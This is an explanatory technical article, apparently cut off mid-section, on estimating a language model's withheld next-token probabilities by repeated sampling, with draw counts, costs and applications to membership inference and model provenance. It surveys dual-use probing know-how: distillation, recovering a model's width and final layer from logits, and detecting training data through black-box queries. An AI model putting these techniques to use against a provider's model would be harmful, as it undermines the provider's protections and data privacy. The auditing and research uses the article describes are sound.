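# Estimating a language model's token probabilities by repeated sampling when log-probabilities are withheld

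## Next-token probabilities and what a provider can withhold

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) from a fixed vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities are its next-token distribution, and software picks the next token at random according to them. Most people who use a model through a company's API, the interface through which programs send requests to it, see only the chosen tokens. But anyone who can send the same request many times can count how often each token comes back and use those counts to estimate the probabilities the company withheld.

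### From logits to a token

The last layer of the model produces one raw score per token, the logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, usually 1. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1.

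Take a toy model with a vocabulary of only four tokens and the text "The soup was too".

| Token | Logit | Probability, T = 1 | Log-probability, T = 1 | Probability, T = 0.5 | Probability, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 5 | 70.2% | −0.354 | 87.9% | 52.3% |
| salty | 4 | 25.8% | −1.354 | 11.9% | 31.7% |
| cold | 2 | 3.5% | −3.354 | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| loud | 0 | 0.5% | −5.354 | 0.004% | 4.3% |

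The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all four multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. At T = 1, "hot" is $e^{5-4}$, or about 2.7, times as likely as "salty", whatever else the vocabulary contains.

To pick a token, the software can lay the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draw a random number in that range. A number below 0.702 gives "hot", one from 0.702 to 0.960 gives "salty", and so on. The software appends the token to the text, the model computes a new distribution for the next position, and the process repeats until the answer is finished. A 200-token answer therefore takes 200 draws, each from a different distribution. Estimating one of these distributions by counting requires holding the preceding text fixed. This is easiest for the first token of the answer,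 where the preceding text is just the prompt.

The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and more negative numbers mean less likely tokens. Logarithms are convenient because they turn the probability of a long text, which is a product of many small numbers, into a sum. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived tutorial, recommends adding log-probabilities to score and rank whole answers. If "hot" has log-probability −0.354 and the full stop after it has log-probability −0.105 (90%), the two-token answer has log-probability −0.459 (about 63%). The table also shows that any two tokens' log-probabilities differ by exactly as much as their logits, so whoever holds the log-probabilities knows the logits up to one shared constant.

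### The settings

Providers let developers set the temperature to balance predictability against variety. A low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it, as the last two columns of the table show. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the sampler takes the most likely token. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* warns that responses to the same prompt can still vary slightly at this setting.

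Truncation prevents very unlikely tokens from being sampled. A real vocabulary has many of them, and over a long answer some would come up. At 0.5% per position, a word as wrong as "loud" would appear about once every 211 tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps tokens in order from the most likely until their total probability reaches p. With top-p at 0.9, the toy model keeps "hot" and "salty", whose probabilities rescale to 73.1% and 26.9%, and the other two tokens can never appear, however many samples are drawn.

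A logit bias is a number that the user asks the API to add to a chosen token's logit before sampling. People usually use it to ban a word or restrict a classifier to a list of permitted labels. Smaller values shift the probabilities. For example, adding 5 to the logit of "loud" makes it as likely as "hot", at 41.4% each.

The seed is meant to make answers reproducible. Sampling software gets its random numbers from a deterministic generator, and the seed sets the generator's starting point, so repeating a request with the same seed should give the same answer. Google Cloud promises only a "best effort" to return the same answer.

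### What the main APIs expose in late 2026

OpenAI documents the most controls. Its chat reference page, *Create chat completion* (version of 26 November 2026), covers every setting above except top-k. Anthropic documents the fewest, with no log-probabilities, logit bias or seed in either the parameter list of its *메시지 생성* ("Create a message") page, as of 24 October 2026, or the argument list on RubyDoc.info's *Class* page for Anthropic's Ruby client.

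Google's position has changed within the past year. A December 2025 version of the Google Cloud page, which uses Gemini 2.5 in its examples, still describes temperature and truncation as ordinary controls. HexDocs' *Gemini.Types.GenerationConfig*, which documents an independent client for the same API, has fields for log-probabilities, a seed and the number of candidate answers, but none for a logit bias. The temperature range for Gemini below comes from CAMEL-AI's *GeminiConfig*, and the range for Claude comes from AWS's *Request and Response*, which covers older Claude models on Amazon's cloud.

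| Setting | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 | Google Cloud, December 2025, with later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | output token, plus up to 20 top tokens per position | none | output token, plus 1 to 20 top tokens per position |
| Temperature | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1, older models | 0 to 2; deprecated July 2026 |
| Logit bias | −100 to 100 | none | none |
| Seed | best effort, deprecated | none | best effort |
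| Several completions per request | yes, but newer models refuse | no | field exists; support varies by model |

A model may not accept every setting listed in an API reference, and the newest models accept the fewest. Many of these are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI warns that support differs between models, "particularly for newer reasoning models". *OpenAI Chat Completions API Reference*, a set of unofficial notes last checked in March 2026, lists temperature as unsupported on o1, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, though its compiler rates the notes as only medium confidence.

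Anthropic has gone further: Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any temperature, top-p or top-k other than the default. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the same three settings can trigger an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October 2026. For Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers, as of 4 December, to leave out all three. Older models still accept changes to these settings. For example, a release note of 3 November on text watermarks covers requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 that change the temperature.

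Google (2026) deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k on 21 July 2026. Custom values have no effect and cause no error on the two models it launched that day, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). In the vendor tutorial *Gemini 3.6 Flash Migration*, Jacey (2026) calls this the one silent failure among five changes, since a program that depends on temperature 0 still receives successful responses. The blog post *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature* reports that Google plans to return an error in later generations.

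The silent version is the worse of the two for anyone who estimates probabilities by counting, because it causes an error that more draws can't correct. Suppose they ask for T = 2 and get T = 1. "Hot" appears 2.7 times as often as "salty", and the logarithm of that ratio is 1. They multiply it by the temperature they believe they set and conclude that the logits differ by 2 instead of 1.

Google discourages changes to temperature for a technical reason. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* says the models' reasoning works best at the default of 1.0, and that lower values can cause looping or worse answers. A provider may therefore remove these controls without intending to defend against anyone, but their removal still takes tools away from people who estimate probabilities by counting samples.

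When a provider refuses to return several completions per request, sampling mainly becomes more expensive. A query is one request to the API, and where the provider allows it, one query can return many draws for a single copy of the prompt. OpenAI's setting for this, `n`, still works on some models, and OpenAI bills for the generated tokens in every completion. Its newer models reject the setting even when `n` is 1, so a thousand draws require a thousand queries, each with its own copy of the prompt.

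Reasoning creates a further complication, which concerns what the counts measure. Claude Fable 5.2 always has its thinking mode on, and the developer can neither disable it nor supply the opening words of the answer. When the model does think first, the answer's first token follows a passage of reasoning that is itself random and differs from one request to the next. Counting answers then estimates

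$$P(a) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(a \mid r)$$

where $r$ runs over all the reasoning the model might produce and $a$ is the answer. This is an average over many next-token distributions. It may well be the quantity an auditor cares about, because it describes what users will meet, but it is not the output of any single softmax, and nobody can work back from it to the logits at one position.

The companies that withhold log-probabilities are those that keep their models' parameters private. If a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, a user with enough hardware can run it and read the entire next-token distribution. DeepInfra, which hosts such models, returns the log-probability of each generated token and up to 20 top tokens per position, as of 28 November 2026. The API that Weights & Biases provides for its hosted models also has fields for log-probabilities and logit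 bias.

### Why users want the scores and providers hold them back

OpenAI's tutorial builds a classifier that sorts headlines into four categories. For a headline about a tennis champion who plays in a symphony orchestra, the model answered "Art" with probability 97.23%, and "Sports" came second at 1.39%. A developer can set a threshold on these probabilities and send cases below it to a person. The tutorial also uses log-probabilities to decide when an autocomplete should offer a word, and to check whether a retrieved article contains the answer to a question. In the retrieval test, the model assigned 99.59% to "True" for a question that the article only partly covered, so an answer with a high probability may still be wrong.

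Researchers have other uses for log-probabilities. In the OpenAI forum thread *Is `logprobs` being deprecated*, from a time when the company's chat models did not return them, one user wanted to generate several completions under one prompt and rank them by how likely they were under a different prompt. Another wanted to build probabilistic inference on top of the model, which requires evaluating a given text as well as sampling new ones. OpenAI later added log-probabilities to the chat interface, which by December 2023 returned up to five top tokens per position and now returns up to 20. Auditors can use log-probabilities to test whether a host serves the model it advertises, or whether a model's answers shift when a name in the prompt changes.

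Providers seldom explain in their documentation why they leave scores out. One likely reason is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A single draw of "hot" gives the student one word, while the full distribution also shows that "salty" was a fair choice, a bit more than a third as likely as "hot", and that "loud" was not. The student learns more from each query, so a competitor can copy the teacher more cheaply. Some companies have reported distillation campaigns spread over large numbers of accounts.

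The other reason is that scores reveal facts about the model itself. The last layer multiplies an internal vector of perhaps several thousand numbers by a fixed matrix to get a logit for every token in a much larger vocabulary. All the logit vectors the model can produce therefore lie in a space with only as many dimensions as the internal vector. Someone who collects enough complete logit vectors can measure that dimension, which is the width of the network, and recover the final matrix up to a change of coordinates. OpenAI restricted the combined use of logit bias and log-probabilities in 2024 after researchers used them to do this.

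How much a provider gains by returning only text depends on how well log-probabilities can be estimated from repeated draws. A single query can return a log-probability exactly, apart from rounding error, whereas each draw is a noisy reading of the same distribution. In OpenAI's tutorial, the headline test ran at temperature 0, where repeated draws would return "Art" almost every time and counting them would reveal nothing about "Sports". The query still returned the log-probabilities in full. At temperature 1, "Sports" would appear about once in 72 draws. For another headline, the runner-up token had a log-probability of −16, or about one chance in nine million. Someone counting draws would probably give up long before seeing that token once, but a single query returned its log-probability.

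The protection gained by withholding log-probabilities depends on how many draws it takes to estimate one to a given accuracy, and on whether an attacker needs them at all. Someone who wants to copy a model's skill, identify which model is behind an API or extract a hidden prompt may be able to do so from the text alone. In that case, making the probabilities hard to estimate protects rather little.

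## How many draws a probability estimate takes

The fraction of N answers to the same request that begin with a given token is an estimate of that token's probability, much as an opinion poll estimates support for a candidate. If the draws are independent and the provider doesn't change the model partway through, the only error is sampling error, and standard formulas give its size.

### One token

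If a token with true probability $p$ appears $c$ times, the estimate and its variance are

$$\hat p = \frac{c}{N}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

The variance describes how much the estimate would move around if somebody repeated the whole exercise. Its square root is the standard error, and about two estimates in three land within one standard error of the truth. Dividing the standard error by $p$ gives the relative error $r$, and solving for N gives the number of draws:

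$$N \approx \frac{1-p}{p\,r^2}$$

The table applies this to the four-token soup model and to three round numbers.

| Token | Probability | Draws for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| "hot" | 70.2% | 42 |
| an even chance | 50% | 100 |
| "salty" | 25.8% | 287 |
| "cold" | 3.5% | about 2,800 |
| one in a hundred | 1% | 9,900 |
| "loud" | 0.5% | about 21,000 |
| one in a million | 0.0001% | about 100 million |

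For a rare token, $1-p$ is close to 1, so a relative error of $r$ requires an expected count $Np$ of about $1/r^2$. A 10% error therefore requires seeing the token about 100 times, however rare it is. A 5% error requires about 400 sightings, and a 1% error requires about 10,000.

Measured in percentage points, the standard error is smaller for rare tokens. After 100 draws, it is 5 points for a token with $p$ = 0.5 and 1 point for a token with $p$ = 0.01. The second estimate is precise enough for a developer who only wants to know that the token is unlikely, but its standard error is as large as the probability itself.

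Relative error matters for log-probabilities because a small relative error in an estimate of $p$ becomes an absolute error of about the same size in its logarithm. If the estimate is 10% too high, its logarithm is about 0.1 too high. At temperature 1, $\ln(c_i/c_j)$ estimates the gap between two tokens' logits from their counts, with a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{1/c_i + 1/c_j}$. A thousand draws from the soup model return "hot" about 702 times and "salty" about 258 times, so their estimated logit gap is 1 ± 0.07. "Loud" appears about five times, so its estimated gap from "hot" is 5 ± 0.45. Estimating this second gap as accurately as the first would take about 40,000 draws.

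### A whole distribution

The same draws serve every token at once, so the cost of a whole distribution is not the sum of the costs of its tokens. It depends on how the user measures error. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute errors, and it has a convenient bound. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2014), in *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ1 Loss*, start from the fact that the average absolute error for one token is at most $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. Dropping the factor $1-p$, which only loosens the bound, and summing over the vocabulary gives

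$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{TV}] \le \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \sqrt{\frac{p_i}{N}}$$

An expected error of at most ε therefore needs no more than

$$N = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sqrt{p_i}\right)^2}{4\varepsilon^2}$$

draws. The sum of square roots measures how spread out the distribution is. It equals 1 when one token is certain and $\sqrt{V}$ when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely.

For five tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, the square roots add up to 1.985, and the formula gives 394 draws for ε = 0.05. This number is conservative, since the average error falls to 0.05 after about 170 draws. For a uniform distribution over 100,000 tokens, the formula gives 10 million draws at the same ε.

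Han and colleagues prove that unless the number of draws grows at least in proportion to the vocabulary size, every estimator will estimate some distribution poorly. When the vocabulary is fixed and the number of draws N grows, plain counting has the smallest possible worst-case error, including the constant factor.

A language model's distribution typically has a few likely tokens and a long tail, and is rarely close to uniform. Suppose the five tokens above share 95% of the probability in the same proportions, and the other 5% is spread evenly over 100,000 more. After 10,000 draws, the expected total variation distance is just under 0.06, and most of it comes from the tail. By the formula, reducing it to 0.01 takes 13 million draws. The tail needs far more draws than the likely tokens do, but it adds at most its own total probability, here 0.05, to the expected distance.

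For a distribution of this shape, setting the smallest estimates to zero reduces the error. After 10,000 draws, most tail tokens have a count of zero, and the few that appeared once get an estimate of 1 in 10,000, which is 200 times too high. Setting those estimates to zero as well cuts the tail's contribution to the error from about 0.05 to 0.025. Han and colleagues show that a cutoff of this kind halves the worst-case error when the only thing known about a distribution is a limit on its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. In that setting, halving the error by counting alone requires squaring the number of draws. However, the trimmed estimates no longer add up to 1, and the advantage disappears if they are required to.

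### Tokens that never appear

A token with probability $p$ is absent from all $N$ draws with probability $(1-p)^N$, or about $e^{-Np}$. For the soup model, "loud" has about a 24% chance of not appearing in 300 draws. If $p$ were above $3/N$, the chance of never drawing the token would be below 5%, so a token that never appears has $p$ below $3/N$ with 95% confidence. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.) After 300 draws without "loud", the upper bound on its probability is 1%.

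That bound works for one token chosen in advance. Adding it up over 100,000 unseen tokens would give a total far above 100%. The total probability of everything that hasn't appeared is the missing mass, and the Good-Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gets at it by another route:

$$\text{missing mass} \approx \frac{\text{number of tokens seen exactly once}}{N}$$

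The number of tokens that appear exactly once, divided by the number of draws $N$, estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of the tokens that never appeared. A token with probability $p$ adds $p(1-p)^N$ to the missing mass on average, since it counts only if it never appears. Its chance of appearing exactly once, divided by $N$, is $p(1-p)^{N-1}$, which is almost the same number. If 30 tokens appear once each in 1,000 draws, about 3% of the probability is still unseen. With 10,000 draws from a uniform distribution over 100,000 tokens, about 9,050 tokens appear exactly once, so the estimate is about 90%, which is correct.

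Good-Turing estimates only the total probability of the unseen tokens, here 3%, and not the probability of each one. A zero count can't show whether a token is rare or has been removed by truncation.

Zero counts matter much more under KL divergence, which compares the true distribution with the estimate as

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{\hat p_i}$$

An unseen token with a probability of one in a billion adds half a billionth to the total variation distance, but it makes the KL divergence infinite because its estimated probability is zero. For the same reason, its estimated log-probability, $\ln(c/N)$, is negative infinity.

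Raw counts account for most of the difficulty of estimating a distribution in KL divergence. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (van der Hoeven, 2025) compares the best achievable KL divergence with the best achievable squared total variation distance, both at a chosen failure probability δ. For a vocabulary of size V, the main term of the KL rate is worse by at most a factor of $\ln\ln V$, about 2.4 when V is 100,000, and KL also carries a heavier penalty for requiring a very small δ. Both losses disappear, and plain counting does as well in KL as in total variation, if every token's probability is above a threshold of order $\ln(V/\delta)/N$, where N is the number of draws. The extra difficulty of KL therefore comes entirely from tokens so rare that N draws might well miss them.

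A user can avoid the infinity by smoothing, which gives unseen tokens a small probability, but the amount matters greatly. The oldest method adds 1 to every count. With 1,000 draws and a vocabulary of 100,000, a token seen 702 times then gets a probability of 703/101,000, or 0.7%, because nearly all the probability goes to tokens that never appeared.

Adding a tiny constant has the opposite fault. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) tests whether a text was in a commercial model's training data. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on, so the paper estimates each word's probability by asking the model for the next word ten times. It adds $10^{-8}$ to each estimate before taking the logarithm. With plain counting, a word that appears once in ten draws scores −2.3 and a word that never appears scores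 −18.4. A word with a true probability of 5% should score −3.0, but ten draws miss it 60% of the time, so its score would depend mainly on chance and on the choice of $10^{-8}$.

Niu and colleagues address this by giving partial credit for similar words. Each draw $\hat x$ adds $\exp((\cos - 1)/\tau)$ to the target word's score, where cos is the cosine similarity between the two words' embeddings and τ is 0.1 in the commercial tests. An exact match adds 1, and a word with a similarity of 0.8 adds 0.14. On Pythia-6.9B, an open model, this raised the average AUC from 79.0 to 85.3 with 100 draws per word. (AUC is the chance, in percent, that a test ranks a random training text above a random other text, so 50 is guessing.) This improves detection, but the score no longer estimates the word's probability, because a word the model would never produce can score well if the model often produces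 its synonyms.

### One in a billion

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) shows how badly counting estimates very small probabilities. Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, that always picked the top token. They estimated how often a particular token would come out on top when the input was assembled from randomly chosen tokens. The randomness therefore came from the input, but the arithmetic of counting is the same as for repeated draws from one prompt.

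"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ and allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model. With that many runs, naive sampling, which counts how often the token appears, has about an even chance of seeing a token of probability $10^{-5}$ at least once, but only about a 1 in 15,000 chance for one of probability $10^{-9}$. Because an estimate of zero could come from a token anywhere in this range, the paper scored naive sampling as if it had given the single best constant as its answer for every token.

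"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" uses about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of input to estimate the true probabilities. At the bottom of the range, near $10^{-9}$, a token appears only about four times, so the relative error is close to 50%. Reducing that error to 10% would take 100 billion draws.

Two methods beat naive sampling in the study, but both use more than the model's output. Importance sampling, which did best, picks inputs that make the rare token more likely. It then weights each result by $p(x)/q(x)$, the input's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one, which keeps the estimate correct on average. Extrapolation records the model's internal activations or logits on ordinary inputs and uses them to estimate the probability of the rare event. A customer who sees only text can use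 neither method, because the study's ways of choosing inputs need gradients and extrapolation needs activations or logits. If the API accepts a logit bias, the customer can use that to make a rare token common instead.

### Later positions and hidden reasoning

So far the estimates have concerned the first token of an answer. At a later position, the user has to hold the preceding text fixed. Some APIs let the user write the opening words of the answer, and then each query gives one useful draw, as before. Otherwise the remaining option is to keep sampling whole answers and use only those that happen to begin with the right words:

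$$N_{\text{total}} \approx \frac{N}{P(\text{prefix})}$$

In the soup example, estimating what follows "hot" takes 1.4 times as many draws as estimating the first token, and estimating what follows "loud" takes 211 times as many. The number of draws grows quickly with the length of the prefix. If each token has a probability of 0.7, a ten-token prefix multiplies the number by 35, and a forty-token prefix multiplies it by 1.6 million.

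Each discarded answer still supplies a draw at every position along its own path, so a large sample of complete answers gives good estimates near the start and along the most common wordings, but almost no information elsewhere.

Niu and colleagues avoid the multiplier by putting the preceding text in the prompt and instructing the model to return only the next word. This works for their purpose because the text they test isn't the model's own. It doesn't work for studying the model's answer to a question, because the model may assign different probabilities to the next word when asked to continue a passage than when it reaches the same point while answering.

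Hidden reasoning makes each draw cost more, because the provider charges for it. The number of draws needed stays the same, because the answer's probability, averaged over the possible reasoning, is still a single number $p$.

Averaging over reasoning passages can hide how strongly each one favors a particular answer. Suppose half of the passages lead the model to answer "yes" with probability 99%, and the other half with probability 1%. Counting answers gives 50%, the same result as if every passage led to "yes" with probability 50%. Distinguishing these cases would require sampling several answers after the same reasoning. A user who can't fix the reasoning would have to wait for it to recur. If each token in a 300-token passage has probability 0.7, the chance that a new sample repeats the passage is about $10^{-46}$.

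### The price of 10,000 draws

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Prompt caching, which stores the provider's processing of a prompt for reuse, costs $12.50 per million tokens to write and $1 per million to read.

Estimating a 1% probability to within about 10% of its value takes 10,000 draws. With a 2,000-token prompt sent in full each time, that uses 20 million input tokens, which cost $200. The one-token answers cost 50 cents in total. If every query after the first reads the whole prompt from the cache, the input costs about $20.

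Requesting several completions at once with the `n` parameter would save more. OpenAI sets the maximum at 128, so 10,000 samples would take 79 requests. According to users in the forum thread *How does `n` parameter work in chat completions?*, the company charges for the prompt only once per request, plus the output of each completion. The last two rows of the table show what this would save if GPT-6 Astra accepted `n`, but newer models reject it.

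| Method | One-token answers | With 200 reasoning tokens per draw |
|---|---|---|
| One completion per query | $200.50 | $300.50 |
| One per query, prompt cached | $20.52 | $120.52 |
| 128 per query | $2.08 | $102.08 |
| 128 per query, prompt cached | $0.68 | $100.68 |

The second column assumes no reasoning, which a user can't count on because the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI lists for this model is "low". At 200 reasoning tokens per draw, the reasoning alone costs $100, and neither caching nor multiple completions reduces that cost. For this prompt, caching is worth using, and adding multiple completions saves little more.

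Short prompts are much cheaper. A 50-token question without reasoning would cost $5.50 for 10,000 draws. Smaller models are also cheaper. GPT-6 Sol costs a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra at the token rates OpenAI publishes for ChatGPT.

These sums are small for a company, but they cover only one probability at one position. For a one-in-a-million token, the same 2,000-token prompt would need 100 million draws. Those would cost about $205,000 with caching and $2 million without, excluding any reasoning tokens.

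### What researchers have settled for

In practice, people who count usually want some summary of the distribution, and a summary can be much cheaper. An early example comes from Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, who used GPT-4 to grade summaries of news articles. When they asked for a grade from 1 to 5, the model gave whole numbers and often favoured one of them, so many summaries tied. They wanted to replace the single grade with an average weighted by probability:

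$$\text{score} = \sum_i p(s_i)\, s_i$$

GPT-4 didn't return token probabilities at the time, so they drew 20 grades at temperature 1 and used the frequencies.

Twenty draws give only a rough estimate of a distribution. If a grade's true probability is 20%, the estimate has a standard error of 9 percentage points. The average grade can be estimated more precisely. If the model gives 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, the average of 20 draws has a standard error of 0.14 on the five-point scale, which is precise enough to break most ties.

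However, when Liu and colleagues used the sampled probabilities, the rank correlation with human judgments (Spearman's) rose only modestly, from 0.502 to 0.514, on a standard set of human-graded summaries. For GPT-3.5, which did return token probabilities, weighting raised the correlation from 0.346 to 0.401. The difference between the two gains may come from sampling noise or just as easily from the models.

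Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) avoided repeated sampling in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, which studied what number from 0 to 100 a model attaches to phrases such as "almost certain" or "doubtful". They used 14 phrases, each with 60 statements in one part of the study and 60 more in another. They could read the top 20 log-probabilities for OpenAI's models and compute the whole distribution for small open models. For Gemini and several others, they took a single answer at temperature 0, because a histogram of sampled answers "would require thousands of requests".

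The formula for total variation supports their view. With 101 possible answers, an expected error of 0.05 takes up to 10,100 draws per prompt. They could have used far fewer, though, because their final histograms sorted the answers into 21 bins and pooled all the statements for each phrase. That takes at most 2,100 draws per phrase, or 35 per prompt. The 14 phrases would still require up to 29,400 requests for each model and each set of statements.

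For some models, a single answer was a poor substitute for the token probabilities. Belem and colleagues compared the two approaches on models whose probabilities they could see. The spread of GPT-4's answers barely changed, but for GPT-4o the gap between the lower and upper quartiles widened by 35 points on a 100-point scale.

People also estimate entropy from very small samples. *ST-EVO* (2026) describes a system that arranges how several AI agents communicate, using the entropy of a model's output to measure its uncertainty. Where log-probabilities are unavailable, the system draws five responses and computes the entropy of the answers. This estimate had a correlation of 0.85 with the one based on log-probabilities. Using it lowered the system's average accuracy from 94.15% to 92.95% and required five times as many calls. A small neural network that estimated the uncertainty from a single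 response did nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.78 and an accuracy of 92.40%, and needed no extra calls. An entropy estimate from five draws can't distinguish a moderately uncertain model from a very uncertain one, because it can't go higher than the entropy of five different answers.

The training-data test by Niu and colleagues is similar but much larger. Ten draws per word give terrible estimates of individual probabilities, but the researchers averaged over about 33 words per text. They also repeated the count with two kinds of passage placed before the text, one from likely training data and one from outside it, and compared the results. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test identified 67% of the texts they had labelled as training data on GPT-5-Chat, 37% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 22% on Claude Haiku 4.5. More draws would probably have helped. On Pythia-6.9B, increasing the number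 from 10 to 100 raised the AUC for short texts from 68 to 84, with most of the gain in the first 70 draws.

Testing 240 texts took about 240,000 requests per model and cost between $78 and $267. Estimating each word's probability to within 10%, even for words with only a 1 in 100 chance, would have taken about 235 million requests. At GPT-5-Chat's cost per request in that test, this would come to roughly $260,000.

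## Identifying a model from a few draws per prompt

Niu and colleagues got a usable result from ten draws per word because they pooled a few dozen words. When the question is about a whole model, an investigator can pool millions of prompts, and one draw per prompt can then be enough.

### Proving where a model came from

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model and suspects that another company's service runs on it, perhaps after fine-tuning (further training on new data). *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests this using the order of the training data. Language models memorise texts from late in training slightly better than earlier ones, so a descendant of the model should assign the late texts slightly higher probabilities. Because developers usually shuffle their training data, an unrelated model should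 not assign the late texts higher probabilities, even if it was trained on the same data.

The test computes

$$\phi = \rho\left(\ln\frac{P_{\text{suspect}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{ref}}(x_i)},\; t_i\right)$$

where $x_i$ is a training text, $t_i$ is its place in the training order and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces the numbers in each list with their ranks and measures how well the two rankings agree. $P_{\text{ref}}$ comes from an unrelated reference model. It corrects for the fact that some texts are easy for any model to predict, a difference that would otherwise bury the signal. For one Pythia model and 20 million tokens, the p-value (the chance of so strong a correlation if the models were unrelated) was 0.21 without a reference model. With a close sibling as the reference, it was $8 \times 10^{-20}$.

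The correlation with training order is small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation of ρ among $n$ texts lies about $\rho\sqrt{n}$ standard errors from zero, so detecting one of 0.002 at five standard errors takes about 6 million texts. With log-probabilities and enough texts, Kuditipudi and colleagues obtained p-values of about $10^{-8}$ or lower for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. For six unrelated models, no p-value was below 0.1. They also found what looks like a labelling error in a widely used Pythia model. It is named as if trained on deduplicated data, but it matched the training order of the non-deduplicated data, with a p-value of about $10^{-60}$.

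### One draw per prefix

If the service returns only text, the investigator has to estimate the probabilities. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on OLMo-7B, an open model with a public training order. They took 3 million training texts, gave the model a 16-token prefix of each, and counted how often the next token it produced matched the original. With one draw per prefix, every estimated probability is 0 or 1.

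| Draws per prefix | Rank correlation of estimates with true log-probabilities | p-value of the provenance test | Prefixes needed (exact scores = 1) | Total draws needed (same scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.85 | $5.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| 16 | 0.92 | $6.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1.2 | 19 |

The correlations of 0.71 to 0.92 are between the estimates and the model's real log-probabilities. The p-values test separate correlations with the training order, which are only about 0.002 to 0.003 when calculated from the p-values.

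It may seem odd that a single hit or miss can correlate at 0.71 with the true probability. But next-token probabilities vary enormously from one prefix to another, and a hit is much more likely where the probability is high. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rank correlation after $N$ draws would be

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 2/N}}$$

or 0.58, 0.82 and 0.94 for 1, 4 and 16 draws. The measured values are close to these. A single draw does better than the formula predicts, probably because many real probabilities lie near 0 or 1.

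A rank correlation also tolerates this sampling noise because the noise is independent of the training order. The noise can weaken a real correlation but doesn't make a false one more likely, so the p-value stays valid however crude the estimates are.

The last two columns of the table give a rough idea of what the noise costs. If it simply dilutes the signal, it multiplies the correlation with training order by $r$, and the number of prefixes has to grow by $1/r^2$ to compensate. One draw per prefix then requires twice as many prefixes as exact scores would. Sixteen draws require only 1.2 times as many prefixes, but nearly ten times as many draws in total. Someone with a fixed number of draws should therefore spend each one on a new prefix. (This leaves out the reference model, which removes some of the variation that the draws capture well, so the true cost of the noise is probably higher.)

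The p-value was higher with 16 draws than with four, although the estimates were better. The p-values for one, four and 16 draws correspond to about 3.6, 4.9 and 4.4 standard errors. A new set of prefixes would shift each by about one standard error, so chance could easily explain that increase. The experiment shows that one draw is enough to detect the model, but it is too small to show how much additional draws help.

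Identifying a model from a few draws per prompt would also be cheap. Kuditipudi and colleagues base their cost estimates on the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini, $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens. At those prices, 3 million prefixes with one draw each cost $24, and 16 separate draws for each prefix cost $384. However, they ran the text-only version on OLMo-7B itself and not on a fine-tuned descendant, where the signal may be weaker. The service must also be able to continue raw text, which many chat products don't do well.

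*Stemma* (2026) addresses the same problem without using the training order. The test builds its prompts from the original model's logits, which the owner can always read, and needs only text from the suspect model.

### Checking that an API still serves the same model

A host can change the model it serves without telling customers. It might update the model, or save money by quantizing it (storing its parameters at lower precision) or by sending requests to a smaller one. Customers can detect such changes by comparing two sets of outputs directly, without estimating any probabilities.

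Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect completions from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, and compute

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

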